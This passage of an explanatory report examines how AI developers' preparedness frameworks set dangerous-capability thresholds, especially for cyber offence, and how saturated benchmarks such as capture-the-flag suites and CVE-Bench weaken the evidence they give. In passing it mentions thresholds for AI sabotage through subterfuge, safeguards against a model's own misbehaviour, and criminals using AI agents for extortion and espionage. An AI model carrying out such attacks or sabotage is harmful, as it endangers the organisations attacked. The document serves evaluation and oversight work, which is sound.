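# Benchmark saturation and capability thresholds in frontier AI preparedness frameworks

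## Setting a capability threshold and choosing tests for it

A preparedness framework is a policy in which an AI developer names levels of dangerous capability and promises safeguards for any model that reaches them. Developers write and publish these policies themselves, and apply them only to very large harms. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the minimum at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. Google DeepMind adopted one in May 2024, making it the third frontier company to do so, according to the newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft now have their own. "Preparedness framework" refers here to all of these policies, though their titles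 differ.

A capability threshold is the level of capability that triggers stronger safeguards. Developers have relied largely on test scores to judge whether a model has reached a threshold, but the strongest models now reach the top of many of these tests. Such tests are saturated, meaning they no longer reliably separate the strongest models from one another. A developer can't tell from a saturated test whether a model has reached the threshold.

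### Why developers adopted frameworks

Developers cannot fully know what a model can do until they have trained and tested it, and serious safeguards take time to build. A framework handles this with a conditional promise that if a model has a given capability, the developer will have specified safeguards in place first. OpenAI (2023) described its first version as a "living document" for tracking, forecasting and protecting against catastrophic risks from increasingly powerful models. Anthropic also values the pressure that public goals put on its own staff, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists this "forcing function" among the policy's past successes.

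The main reason to limit the strongest safeguards to models above a capability threshold is that these safeguards are expensive and get in people's way. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's newer monitoring system uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored work consumes. *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI's post on the safeguards for its Astra model, warns that extra checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including the work of people defending computer systems.

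### From a feared harm to a safeguard

A framework starts from a threat model, an account of who might do what harm and by what steps. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes the usual method for hacking. It was published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include all six companies above. Analysts pick a severe outcome, sometimes based on a past attack such as the NotPetya malware. They write out the "kill chain", the sequence of steps an attacker must complete, and look for bottlenecks, which are steps that stop most would-be attackers today and that an AI model might remove.

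The ability to remove a bottleneck is therefore a candidate for a threshold. Developers could instead base thresholds on the computing power used in training or on risk itself. Computing power is the easiest to measure, but more of it doesn't always bring more danger. Risk is what developers ultimately want to limit, but future risk is very hard to estimate. Capability falls somewhere between the two, and the Frontier Model Forum finds it the most common choice for cyber threats.

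OpenAI tracks a capability in this way only if it meets five conditions. The harm must be plausible, severe, out of reach without frontier AI, and either immediate or irremediable. The capability must also be measurable, meaning that OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for harm. So the framework depends on good tests from the start. If a developer's tests stop tracking the danger, its commitment still stands, but it can no longer tell when it must act on it.

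The last step is to set safeguards. If a model reaches OpenAI's High level in hacking, the company must have security controls against theft of the model. It must also have protections against misuse before releasing the model externally, and protections against the model's own misbehaviour before using it internally on a large scale. If a model reaches Critical, the more severe level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would be good enough.

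### The levels in force at the end of 2026

OpenAI's current framework is version 2, from April 2025, though the company said in August 2026 that it would revise it. The framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and sets a High and a Critical threshold for each. A model reaches High if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and Critical if it poses a meaningful risk of a kind of threat with no ready precedent. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document that covers the company's legal duties and leaves these thresholds as the foundation.

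Anthropic's version 3.4 took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. It has four thresholds:

- significant help to people with basic technical training in making known kinds of chemical or biological weapons;
- the ability to stand in for the rare experts whom a well-resourced team would need to develop novel ones;
- AI systems with enough access, autonomy and capacity for subterfuge that they could plausibly carry out sabotage with catastrophic consequences;
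- the automation of research and development, which Anthropic would recognise if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubled in pace for reasons plausibly traceable to automation.

Hacking has no row of its own, although in January 2026 the Frontier Model Forum still listed an Anthropic cyber threshold that covered novel exploits, complex malware and hard-to-detect intrusions. Anthropic has also changed what follows from reaching a threshold. Its policy now separates the company's own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone.

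Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, dated April, sets thresholds called Critical Capability Levels, at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the developer adds protections. They cover misuse (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, hacking, and harmful manipulation) as well as AI research and misalignment. In January, the Forum recorded the cyber level as providing enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Google DeepMind (2025) also introduced Tracked Capability Levels in some domains, in a note added to that earlier post in April 2026.

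OpenAI's cyber definitions are the most detailed of the three, and a model reaches each level by meeting either of two conditions. A High model removes a bottleneck that now keeps attackers from working at a larger scale. One way to meet this definition is to automate "end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets", which means running a whole attack, from reconnaissance to final damage, on systems with decent protection. The other is to automate the work of finding and exploiting flaws that would be useful in a real operation.

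A model is Critical if, "without human intervention", it can find zero-days of every severity in many hardened critical systems that are in real use, and turn them into working exploits. A zero-day is a software flaw unknown to the software's makers, an exploit is a working method of using a flaw, and a hardened target has strong, current security protections. A model is also Critical if it can devise and carry out novel attack strategies against hardened targets given only "a high level desired goal". OpenAI repeated both conditions unchanged in September 2026, when it classified Astra as Critical.

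The High and Critical thresholds require much the same kinds of skill. They differ in how well the target is protected, how new the attack is, how many systems it works on and how little a person has to do. The definitions don't quantify any of these, including how many systems count as "many". The Frontier Model Forum reports limited consensus on what counts as a security "best practice", so even the meaning of "hardened" is open to dispute.

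### The tests and their vocabulary

Developers have relied most on capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges. The model gets a deliberately vulnerable system and some tools, such as a command line, and must recover a hidden string, the flag. Human hackers have long trained on such puzzles. Grading is easy because the string is either right or wrong, and a developer can run hundreds of challenges on every new model.

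A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which the model must carry out a whole attack by breaking in, moving between machines, gaining higher privileges and reaching an objective. A range can imitate a company's network, with separate segments and realistic security controls, so it matches OpenAI's "end-to-end" wording much more closely. Ranges often lack live defenders, though, so an attack that succeeds in one may fail on a network that people are monitoring.

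Other methods involve people. Security experts can probe a model by hand, which is called red-teaming, or researchers can measure uplift, the difference between how well people do a task with the model and without it. These methods take longer and cost more than automatic tests, so developers tend to run the automatic tests first.

Scores on automatic tests often come as pass@k, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If a model has probability *p* of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success is

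1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With *p* at 10% and *k* at 12, pass@k is about 72%. A model that fails nine times out of ten can therefore get a respectable score if it is allowed enough attempts. But this holds only if the model sometimes solves each task. A model that always solves a tenth of the tasks and never solves the rest also scores 10% on a single attempt, but its pass@12 is still 10%.

The right *k* depends on the threat model. An attacker working on a local copy of some software can fail a hundred times with little consequence, so a high *k* is suitable. Each failure on a live network may raise an alarm, which calls for a lower *k*.

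A test result can be rule-out evidence, which shows that a model lacks a capability, or rule-in evidence, which shows that the model has it. OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, but it did not say that the model had this capability until September.

Much of the standard toolkit is designed to rule out dangerous capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes a rough sequence. A developer first compares the new model with an older one already judged safe, and can stop if the new model is broadly weaker. Otherwise, the developer tests for bottleneck skills, which a model must have to enable the harm. If the model lacks none of them, the developer simulates a large part of the threat from end to end. In practice, these stages often overlap.

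### One chain, from a feared attack to a score

OpenAI's phrase about automating attacks on reasonably hardened targets can illustrate how a capability threshold is turned into a number. The underlying harm is that attackers automate and scale up the attacks they already carry out, upsetting the balance between offence and defence. Treating automation as the dangerous capability assumes that a shortage of skilled labour is what limits attackers today. This seems plausible for network intrusions, which take many hours of expert work. It would be less true of a crime limited by the difficulty of laundering the proceeds safely.

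A test designer must then break an "end-to-end operation" into skills. The Frontier Model Forum suggests testing for planning an attack, discovering a new zero-day, developing complex malware, escalating privileges, and attacking a hardened target unaided. A failed test is reassuring only if the attack requires the missing skill. Attackers can sometimes do without a skill, for instance by buying stolen passwords when they can't break in.

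The next step replaces those skills with a proxy task, a safe and measurable task used in place of the harmful one. Here the proxy is a suite of CTF challenges, and this step introduces the largest gap between the threshold and the test. CTFs cover cryptography, forensics, web flaws and the exploitation of compiled programs fairly well, but they are worse at testing whether an attacker can stay hidden. Players also know that a flag exists and can be reached, an assurance real attackers lack. The "reasonably hardened" condition is barely tested, because the puzzle's author usually put the flaw there for players to find. Where solutions are public, they may also have been in the model's training data.

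A percentage score on the suite is informative only if the test set-up drew out what the model can do. OpenAI says it uses the highest system settings, the best available supporting software and a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds. Even then, it treats any single measurement as a lower bound. Developers also set up their tests differently, so a score of 70% at one company may not reflect the same capability as 70% at another.

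The last step is to set a cut-off score. OpenAI calls this an "indicative threshold", a level of performance chosen beforehand as a sign that a model may have reached a capability threshold. The framework's chapter on measurement gives no figure for any test, and it seems hard to derive one from the wording of High. For example, its reference to reasonably hardened targets gives no reason to choose 60% on a CTF suite over 50% or 80%. The developer has to base the number on something else, perhaps the score of an earlier model that experts examined closely, and assume that higher scores around that point go with greater ability in real attacks.

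Anthropic avoids the problem by not committing to a numerical cut-off. It says in its policy that it cannot yet give highly specific detail in advance about which evaluations will settle whether a model has passed a threshold. OpenAI uses cut-offs but doesn't rely on them alone. A score above a cut-off can lead to "deep dives", such as expert red-teaming or outside evaluation, and OpenAI bases its final determination on a judgement of all the evidence.

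### Why easy tests used to be enough

CTF scores rest on many assumptions, but they worked because for years developers needed them only to rule out dangerous capabilities, and most of the weak assumptions matter little for that purpose. A CTF is easier than a real attack on a protected network, so a model that can't find a planted flaw in an undefended system is very unlikely to succeed at a real attack. Passing a CTF is much weaker evidence that a model could carry one out.

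A hypothetical example shows how much more informative failing an easy test can be than passing it. Suppose a developer initially estimates a 20% chance that a new model has the dangerous capability. A model with the capability would fail the easy test only 2% of the time, and a model without it would fail 70% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a failure lowers the developer's estimate from 20% to under 1%. A pass raises it only to about 45%, which leaves the developer unsure whether the model has the capability.

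OpenAI wants tests with both high recall, so that they catch the models that have crossed a threshold, and high precision, so that they raise few false alarms. An easy test with a low cut-off has high recall but poor precision, which caused no false alarms while models kept failing the test. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI writes that "our models' own limitations" had given it confidence that they were safe to deploy. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* similarly allowed the company to deploy a model under its existing safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds.

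That distance could close quickly. On a CTF test, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 and its GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). Neither score is a cut-off, but failing nearly three-quarters of the puzzles is much stronger evidence that a model is below the threshold than failing a quarter of them. By December, OpenAI was planning as though each new model could reach High.

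## Checking whether a test suite is saturated

A developer has to check a test for saturation before interpreting a high score. A benchmark is a standard set of test questions or tasks. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the best models' scores are statistically alike and close to the test's ceiling, the highest score it can yield in practice.

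Under this definition, a test can be saturated at scores well below 100%, because faulty questions can lower the highest achievable score. A test may be saturated when five models score 91%, for example. On a test with several thousand questions, however, the difference between 96% and 97% can be real. Models that have all passed the human average may also still differ measurably, so passing it doesn't show that a test is saturated. How high the scores are is only loosely related to how useful the test is. For example, OpenAI revised MLE-Bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, by replacing the tasks that revealed little. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra (the safety report published with the model), OpenAI describes the new version as closer to saturation than the original but also more informative.

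Akhtar and colleagues call it stagnation when the top models tie well below the maximum score. Scores on a stagnant test can start rising again when a new kind of model arrives, as happened with models that reason at length or use tools. This can't happen with a saturated test because it has no harder tasks left.

Saturation also depends on which models one compares. In July 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in three versions: Sol, the strongest, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that Sol saturated the company's internal set of CTF puzzles, while Terra and Luna scored lower. OpenAI ruled out Critical capability for Sol after testing it on real, hardened software, then extended this finding to Terra and Luna because they were smaller and did worse on tests such as the CTF set. The puzzles were therefore still useful for ranking the smaller models below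 Sol, even though they no longer showed how far Sol's ability extended.

### An index of saturation

Akhtar and colleagues turn their definition into a number between 0 and 1 that anyone can work out from a public leaderboard. They compare the gap between the best and the fifth-best model with the gap that chance alone might produce. With *s₁* for the best score, *s₅* for the fifth best and *n* for the number of questions, they estimate the standard error of the gap as

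SE = √[(*s₁*(1 − *s₁*) + *s₅*(1 − *s₅*)) / √*n*]

The index then follows in two steps:

*R* = (*s₁* − *s₅*) / SE

index = exp(−*R*²)

A perfect tie gives an *R* of 0 and an index of 1, and a wide gap moves the index towards 0. Akhtar and colleagues count an index of 0.7 or more as high saturation and 0.9 or more as very high.

On a 100-question test where the best model scores 92% and the fifth best scores 88%, the standard error is about 13 points, so *R* is 0.3 and the index is 0.91. If the fifth-best model had scored 70%, the index would be 0.18.

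The formula uses √*n* where a textbook would have *n*. Akhtar and colleagues chose √*n* because their benchmarks ranged from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and they didn't want the largest to look unsaturated just because of their size. As a result, a large test can count as highly saturated while it still ranks the top models reliably. On a 100-question test, an index of 0.7 corresponds to a gap of about 1.9 ordinary standard errors, close to the usual threshold for a significant difference. On a 10,000-question test, the same index corresponds to a gap of six standard errors, which is far too large to attribute to chance.

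The index also measures only half of the definition, because Akhtar and colleagues use the best observed score as their estimate of the ceiling, which automatically puts the leading model at the ceiling. Five models that tie at 30% get the same index as five that tie at 95%, although the first case is stagnation rather than saturation. The error formula suits plain averages, so for pass@k scores Akhtar and colleagues advise estimating the uncertainty separately, for instance from repeated runs.

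Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text benchmarks, most of which came from the reports of major developers. Of these, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, including 14 at 0.9 or above. I would not rely on the exact count, in a policy or elsewhere, because only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band, out of five, when they replaced √*n* with *n*. The order of the benchmarks hardly changed, though, with a rank correlation of 0.92. The index is therefore more useful for deciding which suite to look at first than for declaring any one suite saturated.

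### What slowed saturation and what did not

When Akhtar and colleagues considered all the properties together, age and size had the most consistent links with saturation, with older benchmarks more saturated and larger ones less so. The age trend is weak on its own. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, against 55% of those more than five years old, and the trend in the average index wasn't statistically significant. Part of the size effect comes from the formula, since a larger *n* lowers the index for any given gap. But the effect isn't just an artefact, because more questions give a finer measurement.

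Two popular safeguards, private questions and open-ended answers, made no reliable difference to how saturated benchmarks were. The comparison of answer formats is reasonably solid, with 31 benchmarks in one group and 28 in the other, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. That is too few to conclude that secrecy is useless, and keeping questions private also helps keep the answers out of training data. Still, the result undercuts the assumption that a private test will stay informative because it is private.

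Expert-written benchmarks were less saturated than others of similar age. Akhtar and colleagues couldn't establish why old benchmarks saturate. They suspect that developers gradually optimise their models for any fixed target, even when no answers leak.

For hacking suites, a small number of tasks looks like the clearest warning sign. The suites OpenAI used to judge its High threshold had 63 tasks or fewer in their latest versions, so each task changed the score by more than 1.5 percentage points.

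### Comparing confidence intervals

A tester can judge whether a particular suite is saturated better by examining its scores, tasks and grader directly than by relying on an index. Some outside testers already report such a check. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) records that the independent evaluator METR, which assessed the model in November 2025, told OpenAI that it did not think METR's evaluation was saturated.

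The first check is to compare confidence intervals, the ranges of true ability that are compatible with each score. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, gave GPT-5.6 Sol a set of expert-level CTF tasks. Sol scored 95.0% ± 9.8 points, and its predecessor GPT-5.5 scored 85.0% ± 11.6. The intervals overlap, but overlap alone doesn't prove that two scores are indistinguishable. It's safer to calculate the margin on the difference, which is the square root of the sum of the squared margins. Here the difference is 10 points ± 15, a range that easily includes zero. Sol's interval also runs up to 105%, an impossible score and a sign that the usual approximation breaks down near the top of the scale.

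The same two models differed more on a harder task. In the Institute's simulation of a 32-step attack on a corporate network, Sol succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10. If the models were equally able, a gap at least this large in Sol's favour would occur about 3.5% of the time (by Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts). This is weak evidence, with only ten attempts per model, but it is stronger than the CTF tasks provided.

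Press rankings tend to omit the margin of error. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* puts GPT-5.5 narrowly ahead of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on the Institute's expert tasks. In the GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI reports the Institute's judgement that GPT-5.5 was the strongest model on its narrow cyber tasks, but that its lead was within the margin of error.

Comparing two models task by task can be more precise than comparing their average scores. Both models attempt the same tasks, so only the tasks that one solves and the other fails help show which is better. OpenAI's internal cyber range had 15 scenarios in February 2026, and a model passed a scenario if it succeeded at least once in 16 trials. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) lists 12 passes for GPT-5.3-Codex and 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex. GPT-5.3-Codex passed five scenarios that GPT-5.2-Codex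 had failed, and failed one that GPT-5.2-Codex had passed. If the two were equally able, each would be equally likely to be the one that passed in any of these six scenarios, and the chance of GPT-5.3-Codex passing five or more of them would be 7/64, or 11%. With only 15 scenarios, a rise from 53% to 80% is therefore inconclusive.

### Finding the real ceiling

If models' scores cluster at 90%, the tester needs to know whether the remaining 10% of tasks are hard or broken. If 8% of the tasks are impossible, the maximum score is 92%. A model that scores 90% has then reached 98% of the maximum, so the test can measure almost no further improvement.

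Grading errors have a similar effect. Let *p* be the share of tasks that a model truly solves, *r* the share of correct solutions that the grader rejects and *a* the share of wrong solutions that it accepts. The expected score is

*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*a*

If *r* is 10%, a perfect model scores 90%. The errors also shrink the differences between models, multiplying every true gap by 1 − *r* − *a*. If *a* is 5%, two models that truly solve 60% and 80% of the tasks will score 56% and 73%.

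OpenAI ran into such a ceiling on SEC-Bench Pro, a public benchmark in which a model must find security flaws in JavaScript engines, the programs that run code inside web browsers. The version OpenAI used has 183 known flaws. A model submits a small program that triggers a flaw, and the public grader runs it on the vulnerable engine, on a version with that flaw patched and on the latest version. The grader must also determine whether the failure comes from the relevant source files. OpenAI found that the grader was too inaccurate at this step, which capped the scores.

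For Astra, OpenAI therefore added a second AI agent to the grading. This agent reads the model's work and checks whether repairing the files in question stops the submitted program from working. This tests cause better, because a program that still works after the repair must be exploiting something else. OpenAI also reported the improvement to the benchmark's maintainer. However, scores from before and after the repair aren't comparable. An AI grader also makes mistakes, so a person still has to check a sample of its verdicts.

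SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix software bugs, has similar faults. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that many of the tasks models failed most often had tests that rejected working solutions.

A low ceiling is most dangerous when nobody knows about it and scores are poor, because the poor scores look reassuring. OpenAI-Proof Q&A was a set of 20 questions about real problems that had each delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day. OpenAI used it, among other tests, to rule out High capability in AI self-improvement. In the March 2026 system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI reported that the best score of any model was 8.33%, equivalent to fewer than two questions. OpenAI dropped the test in July after reviewing it and finding that some of the problems could not be solved under the test conditions.

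Even allowing for the faulty questions, the best model probably wasn't near the threshold. If half of the 20 were impossible, it would still have solved only 17% of the rest. But nobody could have made this correction from the published score, and it could have mattered a great deal on a test where models were doing better.

Faults can also make a task too easy. Leaked Token was the only cyber-range scenario that GPT-5.2-Codex passed and GPT-5.3-Codex failed. OpenAI had discovered an unintended vulnerability in the scenario around the release of GPT-5.2-Codex, and patched it before testing GPT-5.3-Codex. If GPT-5.2-Codex passed by exploiting it, the scenario should be excluded, which leaves five that only GPT-5.3-Codex passed and none that only GPT-5.2-Codex passed. The chance of equally able models producing such a one-sided result is 1/32, or about 3%, compared with 11% for the original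 five-to-one split, so this one faulty scenario could change the verdict on whether the range separates the two models.

Someone has to try to solve each task that every model fails, under the conditions the models faced and with the same tools and files, and remove from the total any that nobody can solve. Tasks that every model solves are also worth checking for unintended shortcuts.

### When a model solves everything or nothing

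The standard formula for a margin of error fails for scores of 0% and 100%, where it gives an error of zero, as if the tester knew the model's ability exactly. Testers can easily derive an exact bound instead.

Suppose a model has a probability *p* of solving a task drawn at random from some large pool, and that the tasks are independent. Its chance of solving all *n* tasks is *pⁿ*. The one-sided 95% lower bound is the value of *p* at which a perfect score would happen just 5% of the time. Setting *pⁿ* = 0.05 gives

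*p* = 0.05^(1/*n*)

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved all 35 tasks it was tested on from Cybench, a public collection of CTF puzzles. For *n* = 35, the lower bound on the true success rate is 0.05^(1/35), about 92%. A model that fails one such task in thirteen on average could have got the same perfect score by luck. A tester would need a perfect score on about 300 tasks to establish a success rate of at least 99%.

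The bound for a model that solves nothing is the mirror image. Its chance of failing all *n* tasks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the upper bound is

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

With 35 failures out of 35, the true success rate could still be 8%. The uncertainty is much greater with smaller sets. Irregular, a company that tests models for hacking ability, gave Astra the seven challenges in its hardest category, and Astra solved none. On the same assumptions, Astra's true success rate on such challenges could be as high as 35%.

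The assumptions behind the 92% bound are generous. The Cybench tasks are not a random sample of what attackers want to do, and because they are public, models' training data may include them. At best, the bound applies to other puzzles of the same kind. It has no bearing on hardened networks, because the task pool didn't include any. If a model gets several attempts at each task, the bound applies to its pass@k, not its success rate on a single attempt.

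Perfect scores are even less useful for comparing models. By the coin-toss reasoning above, a model that solves every task can be distinguished at the 5% level only from a model that fails at least five of them, since four disagreements would all favor the perfect scorer by chance one time in sixteen. On 35 tasks, the weaker model would have to score 86% or less. The suite can't reliably rank a model with a higher score below a perfect scorer, and it can't measure improvement beyond a perfect score.

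### How OpenAI's capture-the-flag scores rose

OpenAI's internal CTF scores are the best-known sign of progress in AI hacking. The 96.7% score from July 2026 doesn't belong in the same series as the 27% and 76% scores from the previous year.

| Date | Model | Puzzles | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | Professional-level set, apparently | 27% |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Professional-level set | 76% |
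| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Professional-level set | Level with GPT-5.2-Codex |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Professional-level set | Saturated, according to OpenAI |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Hardest earlier puzzles plus new hard ones | 88.1% (GPT-5.4: 83.7%) |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 63 puzzles that GPT-5.3-Codex rarely solved | 96.7% |

OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) compares 27% and 76% directly. Both models came out after July 2025, when OpenAI rebuilt the set to remove trivial tasks, so the puzzles were probably the same, but the running conditions were different. OpenAI credits much of the gain to compaction, which lets a model keep working after it has filled its context window, the amount of text it can handle at once. The company let GPT-5.1-Codex-Max use up to ten windows. Compaction is a real ability that an attacker could use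 too, but because of it, the higher score doesn't mean the model was three times as good at each step.

Irregular's tests of the same two models support this reading. Irregular found GPT-5.1-Codex-Max similar to GPT-5 or slightly weaker. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved 9 of the 17 medium challenges and none of the 6 hard ones, while GPT-5 solved 11 medium challenges and 1 hard one. Irregular hadn't made full use of compaction, which may explain the discrepancy.

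By February 2026 the professional set no longer showed differences between new models. GPT-5.3-Codex only matched GPT-5.2-Codex on it, and OpenAI took this to suggest no material change in peak CTF performance. Yet GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 scenarios on the cyber range, while GPT-5.2-Codex passed 8. When two models tie on one suite but score differently on a harder one that tests related skills, the tie is at least as likely to come from the suite's limits as from equal ability. In April OpenAI considered the set so saturated by GPT-5.5 that it didn't run the more powerful GPT-5.5 Pro on it.

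By then OpenAI was also using other puzzles. Its launch page for GPT-5.5 lists scores of 88.1% for GPT-5.5 and 83.7% for GPT-5.4 on "Capture-the-Flags challenge tasks (Internal)". According to a footnote, this test combined the hardest puzzles from the system cards with additional hard ones. A reader who missed the footnote might have taken the gain from 76% to 88.1% as modest progress, without realizing that the second test was harder.

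The 63 puzzles of July 2026 were harder again. OpenAI kept puzzles that GPT-5.3-Codex rarely solved, even with plenty of computing power. That model will have been merely unlucky on some of them, so it would probably score somewhat better on a second run. However, this can't explain much of the 96.7% scored by Sol, which came out only five months later. A search for puzzles nobody solves will also pick up broken ones, but Sol's score means that at most about 3% of this set can have been impossible.

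The 96.7% doesn't match a whole number of puzzles out of 63 (61 would be 96.8%), so it's presumably an average over several attempts or a score on slightly fewer puzzles.

### CVE-Bench and the retirement of both suites

CVE-Bench is a public benchmark of 40 real flaws in web applications, which a model must find and exploit in an isolated copy of the software. OpenAI ran 34 of them because of technical problems with the other six. It used CVE-Bench to measure consistency, on the theory that an attacker working at scale must make few mistakes, so it scored first attempts and averaged the results over three runs.

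In November 2025, OpenAI judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max strong on this test but not consistent enough for High. GPT-5.2-Codex then scored 87%, and in February 2026 GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%. Over 34 tasks and three runs, the difference between those two scores is about three attempts out of 102. If the attempts were independent, that is two-thirds of a standard error, which is too small for the test to distinguish the two models.

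The difference still mattered. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.2-Codex had fallen short of the "operational consistency" that High requires, whereas GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass the thresholds on the CTF set, CVE-Bench and the cyber range together. OpenAI used CVE-Bench to measure consistency, so the cut-off apparently lay between 87% and 90%. OpenAI had better evidence in the cyber-range results, and it called the High classification a precaution rather than a finding. But when a cut-off lies in the range where a test is saturated, chance decides which side a model falls on, and a model that scored just below this cut-off could easily have scored above it in another run.

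Later scores changed little. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored below GPT-5.3-Codex, and OpenAI described both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 as slightly better than the models before them.

With Astra, OpenAI retired CVE-Bench and the internal CTF set, the evaluations it had used to assess High capability in hacking, citing saturation. It had used the 63 new puzzles for one family of models before retiring them. OpenAI had already dropped Monorepo-Bench, a test of routine programming work at the company, as scores approached saturation, and it is considering dropping two of its biology tests. ExploitBench, one of the public benchmarks it adopted for Astra's hacking assessment, was already at 100%.

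## Reading a pass or a fail

A model passes a test when it scores above the developer's cut-off. If the test is easier than causing the harm, failing it is good evidence that the model can't cause the harm, but passing it shows only that one obstacle is gone. Strong evidence that a model can cause the harm has to come from a task about as hard as causing it, such as breaking into real, well-protected software. How much a pass or a fail proves also depends on whether the test is saturated and on how well the testers drew out the model's full ability, which is called elicitation.

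### How far a result should move an estimate

Bayes' rule makes this precise, and it is easiest to use in terms of odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(result | capable) / P(result | not capable)

The prior odds express how likely the developer thought the capability was before the test. The fraction, called the likelihood ratio, compares how often models with the capability would get this result with how often models without it would. If both would get it equally often, the ratio is 1 and the result doesn't change the estimate.

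The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its model has the capability, which is odds of 1 to 4. It gives the model a new test that is passed by 99% of models with the capability and 10% of those without it. The likelihood ratio for a pass is 9.9, so a pass raises the estimate to about 71%. A year later the test is saturated, and 90% of models without the capability also pass. The likelihood ratio is now 1.1, so a pass raises the estimate from 20% to only about 22%.

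A failure is weaker evidence when a capable model may have failed because the testers gave it poor tools or too little time. On the fresh test, 90% of incapable models and 1% of capable ones fail, so a failure lowers the estimated probability that the model is capable from 20% to about 0.3%. If poor tools or too little time raise the capable model's failure rate to 30%, a failure lowers the estimate only to about 8%, which is about 27 times the risk that the developer thinks remains.

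| Invented test | Capable models that pass | Other models that pass | Estimate after a pass | Estimate after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh and easier than the harm | 99% | 10% | 71% | 0.3% |
| The same test, saturated | 99% | 90% | 22% | 2% |
| The fresh test, with poor elicitation | 70% | 10% | 64% | 8% |
| As hard as the harm | 50% | 1% | 93% | 11% |

Poor elicitation weakens the evidence from a failure far more than the evidence from a pass, and a pass still raises the estimate to 64%. The test in the last row is good for showing that a model has a capability but poor for ruling it out, because many capable models would fail the test.

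In practice, developers have to guess most of these percentages. They can estimate how often incapable models pass by looking at models they have already judged to be below the threshold. GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna all scored above OpenAI's cut-off for High on the CTF set, and OpenAI judged all three to be below Critical, so a pass on that set is almost no evidence of Critical capability. It could still be evidence of High capability if few models below High would pass. Saturation makes a pass uninformative about a threshold only when models can get top scores on the test without reaching that threshold.

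The pass rate among capable models is harder to estimate. Before Astra, OpenAI had never classified a model as Critical, so it had no example to check its tests against.

### Necessary but not sufficient

In its late 2025 system card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI wrote that excelling on the CTF set, CVE-Bench and the cyber range together was "necessary but not sufficient" for High. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) repeated the phrase a month later. A weak result on any of the three could therefore keep a model below High, but strong results on all three were not enough to show that it had reached High.

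The claim that all three are necessary comes from OpenAI's study of past cyber incidents that caused severe harm. OpenAI found that the attackers in each incident needed to discover advanced exploits, automate an attack from end to end, and work consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid discovery. It then matched a test to each skill.

This reasoning is sensible, but it has two weak points. People carried out those past attacks, and an AI system might not need the same mix of skills. A human team that makes frequent mistakes soon runs out of time, whereas a model could attack thousands of targets at once and succeed on a few. The tests also measure only a narrow part of each skill. CVE-Bench covers only web applications, so a model that is inconsistent there might be more consistent at other tasks.

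Real attacks suggest that a model can be dangerous without excelling at everything. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, recount two cases that Anthropic investigated in 2025. A criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in a month, and a Chinese state-sponsored group had AI carry out 80–90% of the tactical work in an espionage campaign. Neither case came near OpenAI's minimum for severe harm, but both show that people can supply what a model lacks. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews these classifications, seems to have had a related worry. OpenAI reports that in November 2025 the group recommended exploring whether to evaluate routes to cyber harm beyond the two in the definition of High.

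By July 2026 the wording had changed. The cyber capability chapter of the GPT-5.6 system card doesn't call the tests necessary but not sufficient, and the cyber range is no longer among them. OpenAI writes that the CTF results show all three models "exceeding our Preparedness High threshold". Taken literally, this treats a cut-off score as the capability threshold. This had little practical effect because OpenAI was already treating its leading models as High, but using the same wording about Critical would be a serious error.

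### What capture-the-flag puzzles leave out

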